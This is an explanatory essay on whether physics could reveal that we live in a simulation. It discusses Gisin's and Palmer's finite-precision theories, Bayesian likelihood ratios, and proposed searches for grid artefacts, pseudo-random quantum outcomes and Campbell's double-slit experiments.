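The physicist Gisin (2018), in *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, argues for finite detail without assuming that the world computes anything. In classical physics, the position of a marble is a real number, and almost every real number has endless patternless digits. One such number could encode the answer to every yes-or-no question in every language. Its binary digits would come from listing all possible strings of symbols in order of length and writing two bits for each, 01 for yes, 10 for no, and 00 if the string is not a question. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and a marble could be at exactly that distance from a wall. Gisin thinks this is absurd, because storing a bit always takes up some space, so a small volume can hold only finitely many.

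Gisin concludes that the later digits do not exist yet. One chaotic system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole part. In binary, this removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left. If a first digit of 0 means rain and 1 means sunshine, the weather after n steps depends on digit n + 1 of the starting number. For a large enough n, Gisin says, that digit had no value at the start and acquires one by chance along the way. His version of classical mechanics has the same equations and predictions as the ordinary one, but it leaves the future open.

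*Naturalistic intuitionism for physics* (2025) restates the idea more exactly. Each digit has a propensity q, its tendency to turn out to be 1, and contains 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. A settled digit (q = 0 or 1) contains one bit, and a completely open digit (q = 1/2) contains none. If the first three digits of a number are settled, the fourth has a propensity of 0.9, the fifth has 0.6, and the rest are completely open, the number contains 3 + 0.53 + 0.03 = 3.56 bits. A physical quantity may have infinitely many digits as long as this sum is finite.

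Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, replies that Gisin confuses a length with the number that represents it. A pencil that is √2 units long in one system of units has a different number in another, so the pencil itself has a length but no particular string of digits. Kwok is right about a single pencil, but the ratio of two pencils' lengths does not depend on the unit. If one is √2 times as long as the other in inches, it is also √2 times as long in centimetres, and for most pairs of pencils the ratio has endless digits with no pattern. Kwok leaves open how much information a length itself contains, and Gisin's argument depends on the answer.

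If Gisin is right, every world with a limit on information density, simulated or not, has finite precision. His proposal would also be an odd choice for a simulator, who would need an endless supply of new random digits. It makes the same predictions as ordinary classical mechanics, so no experiment could establish finite precision in Gisin's sense, and the defender cannot offer it as an observation.

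### Palmer's finite quantum state

Palmer, a physicist at the University of Oxford best known for his work on chaos and climate, has a version that experiments could test. In the university's *Rational quantum mechanics*, which announced the paper's journal publication in March 2026, he says that quantum mechanics is "more vitally dependent on the continuum" than classical physics because quantum states vary smoothly, although some people think it has already made nature discrete.

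Palmer (2025), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, removes this smoothness. Two angles specify the direction of the arrow that represents a qubit's state. One angle fixes the probability of each measurement result, and Palmer allows only probabilities of the form m/L, where m and L are whole numbers. The other angle must be a whole-number multiple of 1/L of a full turn. He can then write the state as a string of L bits, in which the share of 1s is the probability of one result. He keeps the usual quantum equation of motion, and ordinary quantum mechanics is the limit where L is infinite.

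A system of N qubits has N such strings, or N × L bits, but its state in ordinary quantum mechanics takes 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 2 independent numbers. If L is 16, five qubits have 80 bits for 62 numbers, enough for at least one bit each, but six qubits have only 96 bits for 126 numbers. Palmer expects that beyond this point a quantum computer can no longer outperform an ordinary one on tasks that use the whole range of possible states, such as factoring large numbers with Shor's algorithm.

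To estimate L, he assumes that gravity causes the discreteness. A model by the physicists Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose gives the time in which gravity should make an object in two places at once settle into one. Palmer assumes that this takes L − 1 steps, each as long as the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. The lighter the qubit, the longer the collapse takes and the larger L is:

| Qubit | L | Palmer's limit on fully entangled qubits |
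|---|---|---|
| Electron in a quantum dot | 10⁶⁴ to 10⁷⁰ | about 200 |
| Infrared photon | 10⁹¹ | about 300 |
| Trapped ion | 10¹⁰⁹ | about 400 |
| Photon of the lowest possible frequency | 10²⁹⁸ | about 1,000 |

The figure for the ion should be about 370 by his own formula. He takes the last row as a limit that no technology can exceed, and concludes that no quantum computer will ever factor a 2,048-bit number unless an ordinary computer could too.

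*Is Hilbert space discrete?*, a forerunner from 2005, makes a much weaker prediction from the same general idea. It assumes that discreteness limits the accuracy of each operation to ε. Since factoring a number n takes about (ln n)³ operations, and the total error must stay small, the largest number a quantum computer could factor is about e to the power of ε^(−1/3). If ε were one in a billion, this number would have about 1,440 binary digits. If ε were as small as Palmer's 1/L for a quantum dot, it would have more than 10²⁰ binary digits, and nobody would notice the limit. Palmer's prediction therefore depends less on how fine the steps are than on his assumption that the information in an entangled state grows only in proportion to the number of qubits.

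Ivezic (2026), in *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn’t*, criticises the estimate of L. In 2021 an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy ruled out the simplest version of the Diósi–Penrose model by failing to find the faint radiation it predicts. Palmer says that his theory predicts no such radiation, but he still takes the collapse time from the model. Ivezic adds that it is unclear whether the limit applies to physical qubits or to the "logical" qubits that error correction builds from many physical ones. He also reports that improved methods have cut the logical qubits needed to factor a 2,048-digit number to about 1,400. If the requirement falls below 1,000, factoring a number of that size would no longer refute the upper limit, although it would still refute Palmer's lower figures for present-day hardware.

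No quantum computer has reached Palmer's limit. *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal* (Vicinanza, 2026) describes Helios, which uses 98 trapped ions as qubits and set a new record for accuracy. Palmer's limit for trapped ions is about four times that number of qubits.

If quantum computers did fail at a few hundred qubits, defenders of the signature would have some support. In Palmer's theory, with 10⁶⁴ bits for each of 10¹²² qubits, an ordinary computer could describe the observable universe in 10¹⁸⁶ bits, far fewer than it would need in standard quantum mechanics. But Palmer's theory takes more memory for small systems. One qubit would need at least 10⁶⁴ bits, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, whereas a programmer would use two numbers of ordinary length.

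How the failure happened would also help distinguish the two explanations. In Palmer's theory, the limit depends on the qubit's energy, so trapped ions fail later than quantum dots. If simulators were saving computation, the limit would more plausibly depend on how much computation an experiment takes, whatever its qubits are made of.

### Why the symmetries are so exact

The symmetries of the known laws are far more exact than life requires. Different kinds of particles have the same top speed to better than one part in 10²⁰. If the top speed of electrons were one part in a million below the speed of light, stars would still shine and animals would still form memories. Observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits life, which can explain the first few digits of this agreement but not the rest.

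Selection by inquiry does not explain the rest either, because physicists have searched hard for violations and would have become famous for finding one. They accept broken symmetries when the evidence requires it. Until the 1950s most assumed that the laws were the same in a mirror, but they revised their theories after experiments in 1957 showed that the weak force treats left and right differently.

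Digital physics explains symmetry less well, because a grid would have exact symmetry only by coincidence or by special construction. Gisin's and Palmer's proposals keep the standard equations without explaining or undermining the symmetries of those equations.

The preference for short descriptions is the only one of these explanations that favours exact symmetry over nearly exact symmetry. A law that slightly favours one direction takes longer to describe than a law that is the same in every direction, because the description must also give the direction, the size of the effect and what they apply to. As with the patchworks, there are many ways to break a symmetry slightly, and together they may have a fair share of the probability, but exact symmetry still needs no special explanation on this view. Our laws break mirror symmetry, which is awkward for this explanation because a law that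 treats left and right alike might well be shorter.

The violation of mirror symmetry is also hard to explain if simulators wanted to save computation. The weak force favors left-handed particles, which made it hard to put on a grid, and a programmer who wanted to save trouble would have left out that asymmetry. Exact symmetry under rotation and motion would take extra work too. The simulators might have wanted it for its beauty or because they were copying their own world, but neither reason involves saving computation.

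A simulation would explain certain departures from symmetry better than the other explanations would. *Evidence For Simulation* suggests looking for distant galaxies that behave as if someone had computed them with a cruder, classical approximation, or for glitches at evenly spaced places in one frame of reference. It also mentions faults like the one in Intel's Pentium chip of the 1990s, which got certain divisions wrong. A preference for short laws makes such anomalies improbable, and neither life nor physics needs them. Astronomers and physicists have not found any.

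## How much the signature would shift the probability

The likelihood ratio has a ceiling that depends only on unsimulated worlds. Its numerator is the probability that a simulated world has symmetric laws and finite precision, and no probability can be greater than 1. It follows that

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (probability of the signature without simulators).

If half of all unsimulated worlds with observers have the signature, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, even if every simulated world has it. Someone who starts at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, could then rise to at most 2 to 4, or one in three. If only one in ten of those unsimulated worlds has the signature, the ratio could be as high as 10, and the same person could reach 71 per cent. The ratio has no lower limit above zero, so if simulators nearly always made worlds without the signature, finding it would be strong evidence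 that we don't live in a simulation.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody has measured any of the numbers that follow. They only show how the pieces fit together.

| Simulators | Share of simulated observers | Probability of the signature | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Bounded, observer-centred | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Bounded, physics-level | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
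| All | 1.0 | | 0.50 |

On these numbers a simulated world has the signature half of the time. How much the signature shifts the probability then depends on how common it is without simulators:

| Unsimulated worlds with the signature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a simulation, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 12% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 10% | 5 | 56% |
| 1% | 50 | 93% |

The result depends much more on the share of unsimulated worlds with the signature, which is the number we know least about, than on guesses about the simulators. Suppose 10 per cent of unsimulated worlds have the signature, and the share of simulations that are physics-level rises from 0 to 100 per cent, with the other two kinds splitting the rest equally. The numerator then rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but the final probability rises only from 50 to 69 per cent.

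The 0.2 share for physics-level simulations is generous, because the shares count observers and simulators could run vastly more observer-centred simulations with the same computing power. If nearly all simulated observers live in those, the numerator falls to about 0.3. The ratio is then 3 if a tenth of unsimulated worlds have the signature and 0.6 if half do. In the second case, the signature lowers the probability of a simulation from 20 to 13 per cent.

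The inputs are also linked, because simulators who re-create their ancestors copy the laws of their ancestors' world. If only 10 per cent of unsimulated worlds have the signature, about 10 per cent of such simulations should have it too, rather than 30. This change lowers the ratio from 5 to 4.2 and the final probability from 56 to 51 per cent.

All this assumes that we know our world has the signature, but finite precision is not established. In the 10 per cent case, the probability of a simulation is 56 per cent with the signature and 12 per cent without it. Someone who is 70 per cent sure that our world has the signature should take the weighted average of these two figures, about 43 per cent.

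### Where a starting probability could come from

The 20 per cent was a placeholder. Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, derived a figure just below one half. He merged Bostrom's first two alternatives, extinction and lack of interest, into a "physical hypothesis" on which nobody runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. The rival hypothesis is that one unsimulated civilisation exists along with N simulated realities. He gave each hypothesis a probability of one half, because he saw no evidence for preferring either. If there are no simulations, we are certainly unsimulated, and if there are N, our chance of being the unsimulated civilisation is 1/(N + 1). So

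probability that we are unsimulated = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)).

With a thousand simulated realities this is 50.05 per cent, and it never falls below one half.

Kipping then took into account that we have not created any simulated people. If each civilisation that simulates others makes 1,000 simulations, about 99.9 per cent of all realities never make any. The fact that we have made none is therefore 0.999 times as likely if simulations exist as if they don't. If we did create simulated people, the physical hypothesis would be false, and we would be one of the many civilisations that run simulations. With Carroll's three levels of simulation and a thousand simulations per civilisation, there would be about a million such civilisations, only one of them unsimulated.

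The result of about one half comes almost entirely from splitting the probability equally between two hypotheses. Bostrom told Scientific American that this use of indifference is "rather shaky". One could equally well give a third to each of his three alternatives, or divide the possibilities differently and get any answer one likes. Kipping also did not penalise the simulation hypothesis for its complexity. He concedes that this may be too generous, and told the magazine that Occam's razor should count against such an elaborate model.

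Another assumption is that containing more observers doesn't make a hypothesis more probable. Some philosophers disagree and count our existence as evidence for hypotheses with many observers. If we weight Kipping's two hypotheses by the number of realities in each, with N at 1,000, the probability that we are simulated rises from just under 50 to 99.8 per cent. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) suggests replacing the simple count of simulated and real minds with algorithmic probability, which favours whatever a short program can produce. The answer then depends on how many bits it takes to specify a simulated mind, which is also unknown.

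A starting probability taken from the simulation argument already reflects some of the evidence. That argument relies on the discovery that very powerful computers are possible, and such computers require regular laws. Anyone who knows this already expects roughly regular laws, whether or not the world is simulated. Only features that computers do not require, such as the exactness of the symmetries, could then change the probability further.

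### Features chosen after the fact

Scientific American describes an episode of the podcast StarTalk in which the comedian Chuck Nice suggested that we cannot travel faster than light because otherwise we would reach another galaxy. His co-host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, broke in with "Before they can program it." The idea is fun because it makes a familiar fact look like a programmer's trick, but a clever person can invent a programmer's motive for a good share of the facts of physics.

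Suppose that 20 features of physics each have an independent 10 per cent chance of looking like a computing shortcut in an unsimulated world. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Someone who reports only that feature will think they have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of up to 10, even though most unsimulated worlds would have such a feature.

We can make the same mistake with simulators instead of features. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of simulator, each certain to make a different kind of world, and that unsimulated worlds are equally divided among the same ten kinds. Whatever our world is like, it is 10 times as probable under one kind of simulator as it is if we are not simulated. But if the simulation hypothesis starts at 20 per cent, that kind of simulator starts at only 2 per cent, and the factor of 10 just offsets dividing the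 20 per cent among ten kinds. The probability that we are simulated stays at 20 per cent.

Old evidence can still support a theory, however. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. This was strong evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity in 1915, because the theory had no adjustable number he could have used to get the right answer. The simulation hypothesis has many adjustable parts, including the simulators' resources, tastes and physics. To use symmetric laws as evidence, we would have to settle these before looking at the laws, or at least try to judge them as someone who knew about computers but not physics would.

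### Features whose opposite would also have counted

Finding a feature and finding its opposite cannot both raise the probability that we live in a simulation, but people have treated continuity and discreteness, and at least one other pair, as if they could.

*Evidence For Simulation* counts the linearity of quantum mechanics without collapse as evidence of a simulation, because linear equations are comparatively easy to compute. (Collapse is the sudden change from a spread-out quantum state to one definite result.) The post would also count a collapse that speeds up the computation. Both can be evidence only if some third possibility, such as a collapse that doesn't speed up the computation, would count against a simulation. Elsewhere the post weighs evidence on both sides. It treats the finite speed of light as evidence for a simulation, because that limit lets a computer delay work on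 distant regions, but allows that the correlations between distant quantum particles may outweigh this. It also accepts that laws that magnify tiny errors would count against a simulation.

In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) reviewed the traces that technology might leave anywhere in the universe, including traces of simulators. They write that if the laws of physics allow us to build devices more powerful than any ordinary computer, for instance near a rotating black hole, then either the simulation hypothesis is less likely or advanced civilisations have even more computing power. The second possibility preserves the hypothesis only by giving the simulators more computing power, which removes their reason to economise.

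### Traces that would be hard to explain otherwise

A feature can be strong evidence of a simulation even if few simulators would leave it. Suppose that one simulated world in 1,000 has a certain kind of fault, but only one unsimulated world in a million has anything like it. The fault is then 1,000 times as common in simulated worlds, and finding it would raise someone's probability that we live in a simulation from 20 to 99.6 per cent. Failing to find it would lower that probability only to 19.98 per cent. So physicists' failure to find any of the traces below is only weak evidence against simulators in general.

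If the maximum energy of cosmic rays varied with direction in a cubic pattern, that would be hard to explain without a grid. Davoudi told Scientific American that telescopes have seen no departure from rotational symmetry, and tests with gamma-ray bursts exclude all but extremely fine cubic grids. She also said that a positive result would not be conclusive, since an unsimulated world could have such a structure too. The evidence would be stronger if the details matched a particular numerical method, such as Wilson's, which adds a term to remove unwanted particles. Nature would have no obvious reason to use that exact term.

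**A time step at the edge of stability.** In 1928 Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy showed that a program that computes a wave step by step on a grid needs a short enough time step, or small errors will grow until they swamp the wave. For the simplest method on a cubic grid, the step can be at most the grid spacing divided by √3 times the wave's speed. A programmer short of computing power would choose a step just below this maximum. If physicists ever found steps in both space and time, they could check whether the time step is close to the maximum. That would be only modest evidence of a simulation, because the maximum would also apply to an unsimulated grid with the same rule. A time step that became shorter wherever something moved unusually fast, as in many engineering programs, would be much better evidence. Nobody has yet found steps in time. On a cubic grid fine enough to be consistent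 with the gamma-ray limit, they would be shorter than about 10⁻³⁷ seconds, far too short for any clock to measure.

Engineers who simulate sprays of water sometimes delete droplets below a certain size, because the droplets slow the program down and hardly affect the result. This breaks the conservation of mass. A world in which matter or energy disappeared only where it was too small to matter would look suspiciously similar, but physicists have never confirmed such a loss. Vidal and colleagues mention brief local violations of conservation laws and a drift in constants such as the fine-structure constant. Comparisons of atomic clocks have found no drift in that constant to within about one part in 10¹⁸ a year. A drift would be weaker evidence than such a loss anyway, because several theories without simulators allow a slowly changing field to alter the constants.

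**A generator behind quantum chance.** *Evidence For Simulation* suggests that simulators may lack a fast enough source of true randomness. They would then need a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long list of numbers that look random. Some generators produce patterns that are easy to detect. When numbers from RANDU, a generator IBM distributed in the 1960s, are taken three at a time as the coordinates of points in a cube, all the points lie on 15 planes.

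Physicists have searched quantum data for signs of this kind of order. One approach uses the data as guesses in a test of whether a number is prime. If the number is not prime, at least half of the possible guesses will show that it isn't, and a list of guesses with no pattern should on average do so slightly sooner than a computed one. *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2018) compared a quantum device with several pseudo-random generators in this way. The quantum data showed no strong advantage, and some results were ambiguous. *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability* (Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer, 2021) used a test with nearly a thousand times the statistical power. It involved 100 strings of about 1.7 billion bits for each generator and 8.2 million Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but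 pass a simpler test for primes.

These comparisons cannot show that no formula generates quantum outcomes. Kavulich and colleagues point out that no program can determine whether a given string is truly random. *Indistinguishability between quantum randomness and pseudo-randomness under efficiently calculable randomness measures* (2023) concludes that measures a computer can calculate quickly do not distinguish quantum randomness from pseudo-randomness. A search can therefore detect only a flawed generator. Even a flawed one might escape notice at first, because quantum devices sometimes produce certain blocks of bits too often, and researchers attribute this to bias in the equipment.

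Bell's theorem gives physicists another way to look. In a Bell test, two distant laboratories, which physicists call Alice's and Bob's, choose settings and measure entangled particles. If a program determines the results, then by the theorem Bob's result must in some rounds depend on the setting Alice has chosen. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, prove that Bob could exploit this, provided he knows an upper limit on the program's running time:

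1. In some rounds, both use settings they agreed on beforehand. Bob goes through all programs that respect the time limit, in order, and keeps the first one that reproduces every result so far.
2. After a finite number of wrong guesses, he has a program that predicts his results correctly.
3. In the other rounds, Alice's setting is one bit of a message. Bob uses the program to choose a setting for which his own result reveals hers.
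4. They alternate between the two kinds of round in an order that is too hard for nature's program to predict, so that it cannot behave differently in each.

If the laboratories are far enough apart, the message arrives faster than light. So either no such program produces quantum outcomes, or faster-than-light messages are possible in principle. Nobody has seen one, but this doesn't rule out a generator in practice, because Bob never knows when he has found the right program, and if the generator started from a 256-bit seed, he might have to try about 10⁷⁷ programs.

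A generator might also exist without simulators, so finding one would be most convincing if human programmers had already invented it.

A computer could save a lot of work by treating remote galaxies with classical physics. Astronomers would notice, because the light of distant galaxies contains sharp lines at the wavelengths that quantum theory predicts for hydrogen, oxygen and iron. Unseen matter explains why galaxies rotate faster than their visible matter can account for, which might otherwise suggest a shortcut. It also explains why astronomers find the same extra gravity when they measure how galaxy clusters bend light, and again in the radiation left over from the early universe.

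**Errors that repeat.** The faulty Pentium chip of the 1990s divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. It gave the same wrong answer every time, and only for certain pairs of numbers. A law of nature that failed slightly for a few arbitrary combinations of values, identically in every laboratory, would be very hard to explain without a machine. Physicists repeat their most precise measurements in different places with different equipment, and they have not found such a failure. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and a commenter on *Evidence For Simulation* suggested that this could be a bug in a simulation. The following year the team traced the effect mainly to a badly connected cable.

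Vidal and colleagues warn against an "alien-of-the-gaps" attitude, which takes every unexplained observation as a sign of extraterrestrials. The astronomers who discovered pulsars considered that the pulses might be signals from a civilisation, and held back the news until they had a physical explanation. Strange observations in astronomy have always turned out to have ordinary causes, so another would be weak evidence for simulators until physicists had ruled out most of the alternatives.

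### Campbell's quantum experiments

In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) propose looking for a shortcut that would affect every observation. They assume that a simulator with limited resources would work like a video game and produce a result only when it becomes available to a player. A detector that nobody can read would then not affect the result.

Campbell and colleagues would test this with the double-slit experiment. When experimenters send light through two narrow slits, even one photon at a time, the dots on a screen build up into bright and dark stripes. If a detector registers which slit each photon goes through, the stripes disappear. In the simplest proposal, the experimenters leave the detectors on but unplug the cable to the recorder. In another, they save the screen data and the slit data on separate USB drives, destroy half of the slit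 drives at random, and then look at the screen data. Campbell and colleagues expect stripes whenever the slit data are unavailable.

Ordinary quantum theory predicts no stripes in either case, because the photon has already left a trace in the detector. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Variations of the Double Slit?* replied that experimenters have marked the photons' paths without recording them and found no interference. They also wondered why a simulation good enough to fool everyone would leave this one loophole. More recently, Physics World reported that a very clean version of the double-slit experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with two single atoms as slits, matched quantum theory.

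The most ambitious proposal builds on the delayed-choice quantum eraser. A crystal turns each photon into an entangled pair. One photon goes to the screen, and its partner goes to detectors that either reveal which slit the original photon passed through or erase that information. When experimenters select the screen photons whose partners lost the information and sort them by which of two detectors the partner hit, each group shows stripes. The bright stripes of one group fall on the dark stripes of the other. Brightness follows cos² in one group and sin² in the other, and since cos² + sin² = 1, the full pattern is smooth. *Demonstration of Scully-Drühl-type quantum erasers on quantum computers* (2024) recounts the philosopher Ruth Kastner's argument that the eraser neither erases nor delays anything and shows only the usual correlations between entangled particles. The paper itself, however,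 finds a deeper puzzle in one type of eraser.

Campbell and colleagues let the experimenter wait up to half a minute after the first photon lands before choosing whether to keep the slit information. They assume that the full pattern has stripes when the information is lost. If the pattern were smooth whenever the information survived, the experimenter could create a contradiction by waiting to see where each photon lands and keeping the information only for those on a bright stripe. They conclude that the experiment must reveal a discontinuity in the simulation, results produced for observers, or a paradox, and is therefore "likely to be successful".

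The conclusion depends on the assumption about stripes, which is wrong according to standard quantum theory. The full pattern is smooth whatever the switch does, so the contradiction never arises. Yet under the paper's classification, a smooth pattern where its first steps expect stripes would be a discontinuity and count as a success. Standard quantum theory already predicts that smooth pattern, so observing it cannot raise the probability that we live in a simulation.

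If the simpler tests showed that stripes survived whenever nobody could read the detectors, quantum theory would need a major revision. Even then, simulators would not be the only explanation. The physicists John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner considered the idea that consciousness completes a quantum measurement, which would lead to the same prediction without a computer. According to IFLScience, Campbell himself, unlike Bostrom, says that consciousness is "fundamental to reality" and not a product of the simulation.

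None of the experiments had taken place when the paper appeared. Campbell's supporters later raised money on Kickstarter, and a team at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, began the first one, as Futurism's *Did we really take the red pill?* reported. Campbell's non-profit organisation expected "strong scientific evidence" of a simulation. Houman Owhadi, a mathematician and one of his co-authors, was more cautious and told Scientific American that the five experiments were "just conjectures". According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*, the organisers said the programme was still ongoing in April 2026. The encyclopedia also cites a personal message in which David Chartrand, the organisation's executive director, said that seven quantum eraser tests in Montréal over three years had falsified one version of the hypothesis. The tests are unpublished, but their results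 agree with quantum theory.

### Simulators who hide or repair the traces

Some people believe they have seen glitches. Bostrom is very sceptical of these reports, and his reasoning amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. People misremember, hallucinate, misinterpret and lie, so we should expect such stories in an unsimulated world as well. Even in a simulation, human error would be their most plausible source. Simulators able to create conscious people could also prevent or repair any real anomalies. Bostrom adds that our own brains usually stop us noticing that we are dreaming, although dreams are full of absurdities.

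He also thinks it is hard to design a physics experiment that would detect simulators, because they could alter instrument readings and data files, and that trying may be unwise. The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that if simulators want to study how unsimulated civilisations develop, they might shut down a civilisation that discovers the truth, because it would no longer be useful to them. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a test that could give a clear answer. Arguments like his don't carry this risk, because unsimulated civilisations would come up with them too. The worry applies only to simulators who care about a faithful history and would rather stop the program than repair it.

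Kipping told Scientific American that the simulation hypothesis is arguably not testable, and asked how it could then be science. Owhadi thinks that simulators with unlimited computing power would be undetectable, so a test has to assume that they have limits. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, hold that no direct observation supports or opposes it. They suggest creating simulated universes ourselves, letting those create others, and comparing how they develop with what we see around us. That would show only what simulations run by creatures with our physics tend to be like.

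Bostrom replies that some observations would settle the matter. The simulators could make a message appear before your eyes, announcing the simulation and offering further details. Less dramatic observations would change the probability, such as our own civilisation coming close to technological maturity with no disaster in sight. He doubts that any simple experiment could soon show which of his three alternatives is true, but says the same of most theoretical science.

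Kipping and Bostrom use different standards. Kipping asks whether any result could refute the simulation hypothesis, and none could, because a defender can always suppose that the simulators covered their tracks. But any theory can be protected this way to some degree. According to Quanta Magazine, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a scientist can save any hypothesis from a bad result by changing some other assumption, such as one about how the instruments work. Bostrom asks only whether observations can make the hypothesis more or less probable, and they can.

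If 10 per cent of simulated worlds would have shown a trace by now and unsimulated worlds never do, the lack of traces lowers the probability that we live in a simulation from 20 to about 18 per cent. A defender of the hypothesis can avoid this small drop by saying that simulators always hide their traces, because the lack of traces is then equally likely with and without simulators. But the defender can't then present symmetric laws or a precision limit as a trace that the simulators failed to hide. These features could still be evidence if simulators preferred them for some other reason and saw no need to conceal them.
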